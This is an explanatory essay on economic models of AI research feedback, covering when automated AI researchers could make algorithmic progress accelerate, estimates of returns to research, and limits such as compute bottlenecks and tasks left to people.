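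The condition has a simple meaning. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies their output by 2^λ. It also uses up easy ideas, which makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, p is 1.25. Each doubling then raises research output by 68% and difficulty by 41%, so the growth rate rises by 19%. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, p is 0.75. Output rises by 41% and difficulty by 68%, so the growth rate falls by 16%. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first one takes a year:

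| Doubling of efficiency | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| Third | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Fourth | 7.1 months | 20.2 months |
| Fifth | 6 months | 24 months |

Ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about five years in the left-hand column and almost 25 in the right-hand one. Copying still helps in both, since a human workforce of fixed size that also took a year for the first doubling would need 48 months for the fifth if β were 0.5, and 96 months if β were 0.75.

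Jones's figures for chips would easily meet the condition, but his figures for the whole economy would not, so it matters a good deal which of the two AI research resembles.

The substitution L = K·A also assumes that the same A applies to training and running a model. Until now, A has measured how little computation it takes to train a model, but the number of copies depends on how little it takes to run one. These usually improve together, since a smaller model that performs as well takes less computation both to train and to run. But a developer may train a small model for longer than usual, which takes more computation at first but less each time someone uses the model.

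The other assumption is that people do none of the research. Suppose people and AI do the same kinds of work, and AI supplies a share s of the labor. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds only s% to research labor, and p becomes 1 + sλ − β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, growth accelerates only once AI supplies more than two-thirds of the labor. A developer could therefore get useful help from AI for years before the feedback became strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

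Toby Ord of Oxford University, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this process a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the researchers become more numerous but none becomes smarter. Counting copies avoids having to measure intelligence. It also makes the model something of a lower bound, because the AI could at any point work on becoming more intelligent instead, and presumably would when that was more productive. The model can produce runaway growth even though it leaves out what Yudkowsky cared about most, an improvement in the mind that does the work.

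### Three earlier versions

Solomonoff wrote equations for a loop of this kind in 1985. He imagined a machine about as capable as a human computer scientist, and expected that within about ten years of its appearance people could build ten thousand copies, enough to match the whole profession. He assumed that the artificial part of the profession grows each year by the money people spend on it multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys. He also assumed that the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the profession. Computing power per dollar was doubling every four years at the time, so a profession twice as large would double it every two.

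Together these assumptions make the profession grow at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, as population does in Kremer's simplest model. Solomonoff guessed that by 2025 ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year on more of them, the equations would reach infinity after 11 years. At $100 million a year this would take 4.6 years, and at $1 million a year it would take 21.5. He did not expect growth to actually become infinite, but he thought a hundredfold increase in those 11 years was very likely.

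Nothing in Solomonoff's equations makes discoveries harder. In Jones's terms, β is zero and λ is one, the most favourable values in the usual range. Solomonoff knew this was the weak point. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend.

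Hanson announced another early version in September 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* and later developed it into *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, total labor is human labor plus the labor of machines intelligent enough to replace people, and employers can add machines as fast as they want. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years and that technology in general improves by 1% a year. As long as computers only help people do their jobs, the world economy grows by 4.3% a year. Once they can replace people, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If jobs that earn 5% of output remain reserved for people, it doubles every 27 months.

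Hanson called these estimates conservative because in this version the machines do nothing to speed up technology. Growth jumps to a higher rate and stays there. He also tried a variant in which technology improves as the economy gains experience of production. In that variant, moving work worth just 1% of output from people to machines made growth accelerate without end. That result is too sensitive to establish a threshold, and Hanson went back to the conservative version. But Hanson, the best-known gradualist, had shown that manufactured workers could end steady growth. He could still doubt a local explosion because the machines in his model are for sale.

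In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied the idea to research itself. One of them is the Jones who devised this equation. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation that has been going on for at least 200 years, a view close to the gradualists'. In one of their examples, machines take over every research task, and λ is 1. A more productive economy can afford more machines, so the number of machines grows with technology, and p is in effect 2 − β. Technology then goes to infinity in finite time if β is below 1, which is again the condition λ > β.

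Aghion and colleagues raised several objections to their own example. One was that if some essential research tasks still need people, those tasks limit the whole process. They also asked whether β would be the same for machines. Ideas may get harder to find partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything, and an AI that can take in far more knowledge than a person might avoid this. But if ideas get harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones, replacing the researchers would not help. Estimates of β from human research combine both effects, so they may overstate the difficulty for AI researchers, but they don't show by how much.

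These three models all depend on hardware that somebody has to build and pay for. In Solomonoff's model the profession buys more computers every year, in Hanson's employers order more machines, and in the 2017 paper the economy reinvests its output. The loop in L = K·A runs on existing chips, so it could repeat much faster, without a new factory or a larger budget.

### How many copies could one developer run?

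In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. They compared the amount of text that its chips could produce with the amount of thinking a person does in a working day. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The calculation goes as follows:

- OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors for running finished models, enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day.
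- GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, which gives somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate from the number of messages sent by ChatGPT gave about 20 trillion. Combining the two, they settled on 19 trillion.
- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
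- But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

The final estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Other methods give much lower numbers. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, as some researchers assume, the same chips could match only about 100,000 brains.

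OpenAI has since acquired many more chips. At the end of 2025 it was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, and it had spent about half of that year's computing on running models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Half of 1.74 million is 870,000, or 1.8 times the earlier 480,000. The estimate of 7 million workers therefore rises to about 13 million, even without better software.

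No company would use all of those chips to run AI researchers, because it needs most of them to serve its customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes that a leading company uses 6% of its computing power for AI researchers. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 6% would have been about 105,000 H100s, enough for 1.5 million workers by the same method. Even the bottom of Denain and colleagues' range, scaled down to 6%, comes to almost 90,000 workers, compared with their estimate of around 10,000 total staff at the leading laboratories. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

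These figures count workers only on tasks that the models can already do, so they don't mean that OpenAI could replace millions of people. In practice it has used far fewer copies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which suggests that its use of agents was limited more by finding work to hand over than by the number of copies available.

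Copying an AI researcher costs almost nothing, but running each copy costs money. Denain and colleagues estimated that an hour's worth of debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. The copies also compete with customers for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

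### Is a million copies worth a million people?

Copies of one model have all learned from the same data by the same procedure, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of the errors in a program. If they miss errors independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three, but if they are copies that overlook the same things, one in ten does. This also matters for Hanson's view that most progress comes from thousands of small insights spread over a large community, since the members of such a community are useful partly because they have had different experiences and want different things.

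The copies don't have to stay identical, though. A developer can give them different instructions and material, or mix several models. Denain and colleagues suggest that millions of copies could learn from their own work and share what they learned, which people can do only slowly. Testing also helps, because a bad idea usually fails its experiment no matter how many copies favored it. But testing doesn't supply good ideas that every copy has missed. Shared blind spots are therefore probably a smaller problem when searching for faster code, where anyone can measure the result, than when searching for a new approach to AI.

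A large workforce also duplicates effort, which λ measures. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a laboratory's efficiency improves by something like 400% a year. Ten times as many researchers might raise this to 4,000%, but the essay calls that unlikely, because human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical gains. Automated researchers might only double the rate, or raise it by 20%. These three outcomes are illustrations, not measurements, but if each is the effect of a tenfold increase in researchers, they correspond to a λ of 1, 0.3 and 0.08. With either of the lower two values, progress could accelerate only if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose very slowly.

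In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff wrote that two scientists who work separately produce about twice as much as one, but far more if they communicate well. People have to put their thoughts into words to share them, whereas the parts of one large machine could have access to everything the other parts were doing. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be more than n times as productive, which would mean a λ above 1. Today's copies have little of this advantage yet because they mostly communicate by writing text to one another, although they read and write much faster than people do.

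A developer can also use its chips to run fewer copies at a higher speed. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast avoids the duplicated work that might occur among ten researchers. Both are the same amount of labor in the Jones equation, so a λ estimated from the growth of human staffs may be too low for a laboratory that can run copies faster instead of running more of them.

Making researchers faster or more numerous doesn't help much with steps that must happen one after another. Suppose each new model takes a year, with nine months of research followed by a three-month training run. Even if unlimited copies reduced the research time to nothing, each model would still take three months, so progress would be at most four times as fast. Ord expects this kind of limit on generation time.

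Better software also shortens some of the waiting. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train an equally capable model in half the time, so the three months become six weeks. Some improvements, such as a better program for running the model, need no new training. But a developer that wants a more capable model, rather than more copies of an equally capable one, may put the savings into a larger training run that takes as long as before.

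## How strong must the feedback be to accelerate by itself?

Yudkowsky asked in 2013 how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, but gave no number. Economists and AI researchers have since turned to a related quantity, the return to research, r = λ/β, which they can estimate from records of past research. This return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates when r is above 1, which is the same as the condition λ > β for copied researchers.

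For example, suppose the AI researchers never duplicate one another's work. If r is 1.5, doubling their cumulative effort raises efficiency 2.8-fold, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many researchers. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, but they finish it in 71% of the time the previous one took. If r is 0.5, the chips can run only 1.4 times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes 41% longer than the previous one.

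### Estimates from chess and other software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the results by the growth rate of the effort. American productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. This works well when both have grown steadily for a long time. For other cases, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) adds random shocks to the Jones equation and fits λ and β to the data.

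Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured its efficiency by how much less computation newer versions needed to play equally well, and research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. The fitted equation gives only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is just under the threshold of 1 but within the margin of error. If Stockfish did all its own research on fixed hardware, the fitted values of λ (0.39) and β (0.48) imply that each doubling of its efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last.

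For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had little more than an average rate of progress over several years. They counted the authors who published on each subject as a measure of effort, and combined these figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β:

| Field | Middle estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
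| SAT solvers (programs for logical puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four middle estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The SAT solver estimate also rests on some of the weakest data. Its rate of progress comes from combining another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

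The low figure for the whole economy is also uncertain. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 66 years of data provide about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical confidence, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Few people believe that, but anyone who takes r for the economy to be about 0.3 is relying on prior beliefs about research as well as on the data Bloom and colleagues collected.

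### What would follow full automation?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, used evidence of this kind to argue that once AI did all the research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. They considered two obstacles: training a new system takes months, and testing ideas takes a lot of computation. They replied that better algorithms have historically made training and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster.

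Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to work out how dramatic the result would be. They imagined an AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. To estimate the return after that point, they started from the figure for computer vision and adjusted it several times:

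| Step | Estimate after the step |
|---|---|
| Past progress in training computer-vision models | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models, which doubles the benefit | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines, for which nobody has yet tried the easy ideas | 1.7 |
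| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden halve r, the ratio λ/β, before comparing it with the threshold. They do this because research needs chips for experiments as well as researchers, and they weight the two equally. Their middle values of λ and β give an r of 2.4, so the figure they compare is 1.2.

The upward adjustments nearly triple the starting figure, and the downward ones then cut the result by more than two-thirds. Any of the larger adjustments could determine whether the estimate is above or below 1. For example, the doubling for capability is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and without it the estimate would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is their middle estimate divided and multiplied by three. They spread probability evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale,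 which alone implies a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate after full automation.

Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much faster progress would become on the day the company started using such an AI. In one of their calculations, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress only 2.8 times as fast, because much of their work overlaps, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together, these changes make progress 15 times as fast. They chose a more cautious middle value of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

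This initial jump matters much more than r in their central case. They assume r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. With all their middle values, progress starts at eight times the recent pace and speeds up by only about another sixth, over roughly three months, before it begins to slow down. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the research. An r of 0.9 instead of 1.2 would make less difference to the first year than readers might expect from the word "threshold".

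They ran the model many times with different values and found about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. A year's worth of progress here means a year at the recent pace, about half of which came from extra chips. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

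### When several fields improve one another

All these estimates treat AI software as a single field. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 working paper, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model several fields, where progress in one can speed up progress in others. Cunningham and colleagues describe the paper's condition for explosive growth and apply it to AI.

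Suppose one group of researchers works on training models and another on running them more cheaply. In each field, methods that are 1% better raise that field's own yearly improvement by 0.8%. Since p is 0.8, growth in each field would slow down if left alone. But if a 1% gain in either field also raises the other's yearly improvement by 0.3%, then when both fields get 1% better, each one's yearly improvement grows by 1.1%, and growth accelerates in both. If a 1% gain in one field raised the other's yearly improvement by only 0.1%, the total would be 0.9% and growth would slow down.

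The effects of many fields of unequal strength can't simply be added, so Davidson and colleagues put them in a matrix. Each entry is the effect of one field's level on another field's rate of improvement. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1. The effects have to form a feedback loop. If training research helped the other group but received no help in return, the eigenvalue would stay at 0.8, however large the help.

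This is the mathematics of Hanson's "storm", and it supports his claim that a storm needs strong aid. But the example also shows that measuring each field separately can mislead, because someone who did so would find diminishing returns in every field and might conclude that the whole system could not accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same method to include money in the loop. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This is much like the loop Hall expected to come first. If the revenue loop is strong enough, progress can accelerate even without better algorithms. The authors leave this loop out of their calibration because it is slower and needs five more elasticities, several of which nobody has measured well.

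### The condition while people still do research

A threshold for full automation can't tell us whether AI progress is sustaining itself now, when people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore follow a small gain in efficiency all the way around the loop. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

r × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1

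Each response is an elasticity. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capabilities by 3%, and each 1% rise in capabilities raises research effort by 0.2%. Research effort then rises by 0.6%, which yields 0.6λ% more improvements a year. Existing technology also affects research directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β in the Jones equation. Growth accelerates if the total, 1 − β + 0.6λ, is above 1. This is equivalent to 0.6λ/β being above 1, which is the general condition with these numbers substituted.

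The condition covers full automation. If AI supplies all the research effort and better software only allows more copies, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort. The two responses then multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues used the best figures they could find. To calculate r, they took an estimate that efficiency triples each year and assumed that research effort also triples, since staff and chips have both been growing at about that pace. Equal growth rates give an r of 1.

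They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale. Models trained with twice as much computation have tended to score about 4.5 points higher. Because they define capabilities as the exponential of the index, the elasticity is about 6.5. They assume that a better method raises the score as much as the extra computing power it replaces.

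They found almost no evidence for the remaining number, how much research effort responds to capabilities, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Dividing 1 by 1 × 6.5 gives 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

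For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic later estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

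With 9% in place of 15%, the whole product is about 0.6. If β is 0.5, p is then about 0.8, compared with 0.5 if AI gave its developers no help. By this estimate the feedback is substantial, but progress would still slow if laboratories stopped adding staff and chips.

### How reliable is the calibration?

The result depends heavily on the two growth rates behind r. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves run as high as tenfold a year, a figure from Anson Ho, one of Erdil's co-authors. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, because laboratories now use so much more AI for coding. The table repeats the calculation with other values, of which the fivefold growth in effort is only an illustration:

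| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | r | Extra effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |

If Ho's figure is right and the others stay the same, the threshold drops to 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

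But 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the engineers overestimated their gain. The engineers were also describing their own tasks, and research needs chips as well as labor. If labor has half the weight, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a fourfold gain in labor only doubles research effort. That works out to about 4% per index point, below even the 7% threshold.

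The figure of 6.5 is better measured, but some evidence suggests that new methods help large models more than small ones. If they do, that would contradict the assumption that methods and computing power are interchangeable.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the missing response from what laboratories spend. Older studies imply that one more index point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI. Multiplying this percentage by the share of the research budget that goes to running AI gives the effect on total research effort. At the higher value, a laboratory would reach the 15% threshold by spending about half its research budget on running AI, but at the lower value even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No laboratory publishes this share, and the studies are out of date, but the calculation suggests that the loop can't become self-sustaining while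 most of the money still goes to people and experiments, unless r is well above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If most of the gain in productivity came in the last few of the 16 points averaged, the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average is. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

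### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

Feedback above the threshold can make growth accelerate without making it reach infinity at a definite date. In the formula dA/dt = cA^p, any p above 1 does lead to infinity at a definite date, but Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on the formula. If dA/dt = A log A instead, the growth rate keeps rising and A eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but A is still finite at every date, and its number of digits grows exponentially. This might happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the community grew.

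Because developers improve AI in rounds, its progress could fall between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. Few equations fall in this range, and Ord would have treated them as a curiosity if AI improved continuously. Under the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the improvement instead comes in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A, then A is only 2 after the first year, followed by 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. A then grows far faster than exponentially but does not become infinite at any date.

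There is an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. A would become infinite by then even if each round added the same small amount. Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers, who ran on the chips they were designing, were in this position. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, there are 83 rounds in about the first five years and more than 12,000 in the first ten. But the number of rounds in any fixed period is always finite, so there is no asymptote, however much each round adds.

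Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Rewriting the instructions that guide an AI may take seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, and designing a better training run takes months. He finds it plausible that each round would keep improving AI by a fixed percentage while the generation time fell to some minimum. If each round makes AI 50% better, and the time for a round falls from a year to a month, growth speeds up from 1.5-fold a year to about 130-fold a year. It then stays at that rate until AI approaches some limit on how good it can get.

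Growth on a path like this starts out exponential, accelerates for a while and then settles into a much faster exponential. Changes of growth mode in Hanson's history of the economy follow the same pattern. A period of self-sustaining acceleration would therefore fit his picture of growth quite well, as long as it happened across the economy rather than in one laboratory.

Ord's results also limit what anyone can learn from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the loop, but measurements cover only a short stretch of it. A product above 1 this year would be evidence for an explosion, and a product below 1 would be evidence against one, but in either case the returns might change next year. If the growth rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30% a month, growth would be faster than exponential, yet that pattern could continue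 forever without reaching an asymptote. Ord suggests that governments might require laboratories to report their generation times, which would show how much further the loop could speed up.

He does not think any of this makes fast progress safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

### What would be accelerating?

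Efficiency could also accelerate without AI getting better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and the loop requires only the narrow ones. They think acceleration is more likely in these narrow capabilities in the near term, and in work such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Other abilities might improve much more slowly, perhaps because there is too little data to train them.

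Hanson's view of intelligence as a bundle of separate abilities predicts something like this. That outcome would be less reassuring than he hoped, because a loop that improves only algorithms can still give its owner far more AI researchers. Narrow progress may also lead to broader progress, for instance if an AI trying to improve its test scores discovers a way to learn from much less data.

The choice of measure can also create a false impression of an explosion. METR's time horizon measures how long a task can be, in the time a person would need, before AI becomes unreliable at it. Ord points out that this number could go to infinity just because an AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks in the test, though it might still be worse than people at other things. Cunningham and colleagues' condition avoids one such problem because it doesn't depend on the size of an index point.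 If each point were half as large, the response of capabilities to efficiency would double, the response of research effort to capabilities would halve, and the product would be the same.

### From a difference of kind to a difference of degree

In 2008 Hanson asked Yudkowsky how to tell a "tremendous" effect of computing power on progress from a "fractional" one, and got no usable answer. The product of the three numbers now provides one. Chip making shows why all three are necessary. Jones's figures put r for chips at about 5, far above 1, but better chips did not do the work of chip engineers, so Intel had to keep hiring them. A gradualist who says that Intel also improved itself is right that there was a loop, but leaves out how weak this response was.

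That response can grow without any qualitative change. In the earlier example, where people and AI shared the work, r was 1.5, and progress accelerated once AI supplied more than two-thirds of the labor. The work AI took over before then may have been ordinary, such as fixing programs and running experiments.

The estimates don't support Yudkowsky's early claim that a closed loop must fizzle or explode, either. Most software estimates are fairly close to the threshold of 1, where progress speeds up or slows down only gradually.

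These numbers don't show whether one project could outpace the others. The data on staff, chips and efficiency come mostly from an industry whose laboratories learn from one another, so an r estimated from them may be too high for a company working alone. A laboratory that stopped learning from its rivals would have to make every discovery itself, so its product could be below 1 even if the industry's was above 1.

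## What could hold the feedback back?

In 2008 Hanson complained that almost anyone can make a formula go to infinity by leaving out whatever damps growth. People who hold a version of his view today name the damping factors. They grant that AI may soon supply nearly unlimited research labor, but point out that research also needs things labor may not be able to replace, such as chips for experiments, data, time and, for now, people.

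### Tasks left to people

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks and AI makes nine weeks of the work instant. The project still takes a week, so the laboratory finishes projects at most ten times as fast, no matter how many copies of the AI it runs. Aghion and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, and one of them, Benjamin Jones, has since repeated it, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the remaining work might be whatever requires "taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running.

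This limit doubles to twentyfold if AI takes over half of the remaining week, and another halving doubles it again. The limit therefore depends heavily on how long the last tasks take to automate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a theoretical result by Davidson and colleagues that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks those will be, or how much they would slow progress.

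### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose equation for research appears throughout this debate, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

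Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much this matters. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, no amount of one can replace any of the other, while if it is 1 or more, enough of one can raise output without limit. The formula applies when σ is below 1, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

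| Share of the economy that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times the output | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (work that a person could do remotely at a computer) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

If AI does 90% of the work and σ is 0.5, the result is the same as for the ten-week project. If σ is 0.3, infinitely good AI for all cognitive work would make the economy only 19% larger.

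Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the search for ideas and new ideas speed up automation. Jones concludes in his slides that growth could explode, but slowly. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

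The historical part of Jones and Tonetti's paper supports the idea that automation is a familiar process. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines for tasks that were already automated would have achieved little. They got the number of tasks automated each year by asking ChatGPT, a method they admit is "heroic".

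Two assumptions make the simulation a poor guide to an AI laboratory. It automates research and all other work together in a single process, so it can't represent a company that has automated its research while nursing homes and building sites still depend on people. It also sets β at 3, the figure for the whole American economy, although estimates for software are far lower. The simulation may therefore be right about national income and still miss a rapid acceleration inside the AI industry.

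Some critics object to the economic forecast too. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), questions the assumption that production needs a fixed set of tasks and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. A firm that can't automate a task can sometimes redesign its work to need less of it. Jones and Tonetti considered new tasks, but in their model each new task is another possible weak link, so they count inventions as new ways of doing old tasks.

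Erdil and Besiroglu had already answered the weak-links argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They point out that a one-time gain can be very large, and that growth would be explosive while the gain was arriving. If output rose tenfold over a decade, for example, it would grow by 26% a year. They also cite estimates that put the elasticity between capital and labor in the United States between 0.45 and 0.87. If the same range applied to the elasticity between tasks, σ, automating 90% of the economy would multiply output by 7 at the low end and by 5 million at the high end. The weak-links argument is sound for any σ below 1, but the value of σ determines whether the limit is low enough to matter.

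### Can more thinking replace experiments?

A laboratory that has automated all its research labor still needs chips to test ideas. Economists describe such a combination of inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. Let F be research effort, L labor and E experimental compute. If labor and compute have equal weights:

F = (½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to F = 2LE/(L + E). Start with one unit of each, so that F is 1. If labor doubles and compute stays the same, F rises to 1.33. With ten times the labor it reaches 1.8, and with unlimited labor it reaches 2. A million AI researchers would then be worth no more than twice the original staff, because they would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Other values of σ give very different results:

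| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

People who discuss this usually ask whether σ is above or below 1. There is always a ceiling when σ is below 1, but at 0.9 it is so high that a laboratory might run out of ideas long before reaching it.

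*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how σ changes the condition for acceleration under full automation. If σ is above 1, the condition is still λ > β. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, λ must exceed 2β, which is why Davidson and Houlden halved r. If σ is below 1, more labor eventually stops helping, and acceleration can continue only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier in percentage terms. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a fixed human staff.

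They also tried to measure σ, using 27 yearly observations of wages, staff, and the price and amount of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should then buy a lot more compute for each researcher, and one that can't should keep the ratio about the same.

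For every 1% that wages rose relative to the price of compute, the companies' research compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. That gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so compute and labor seem easy to substitute for each other, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

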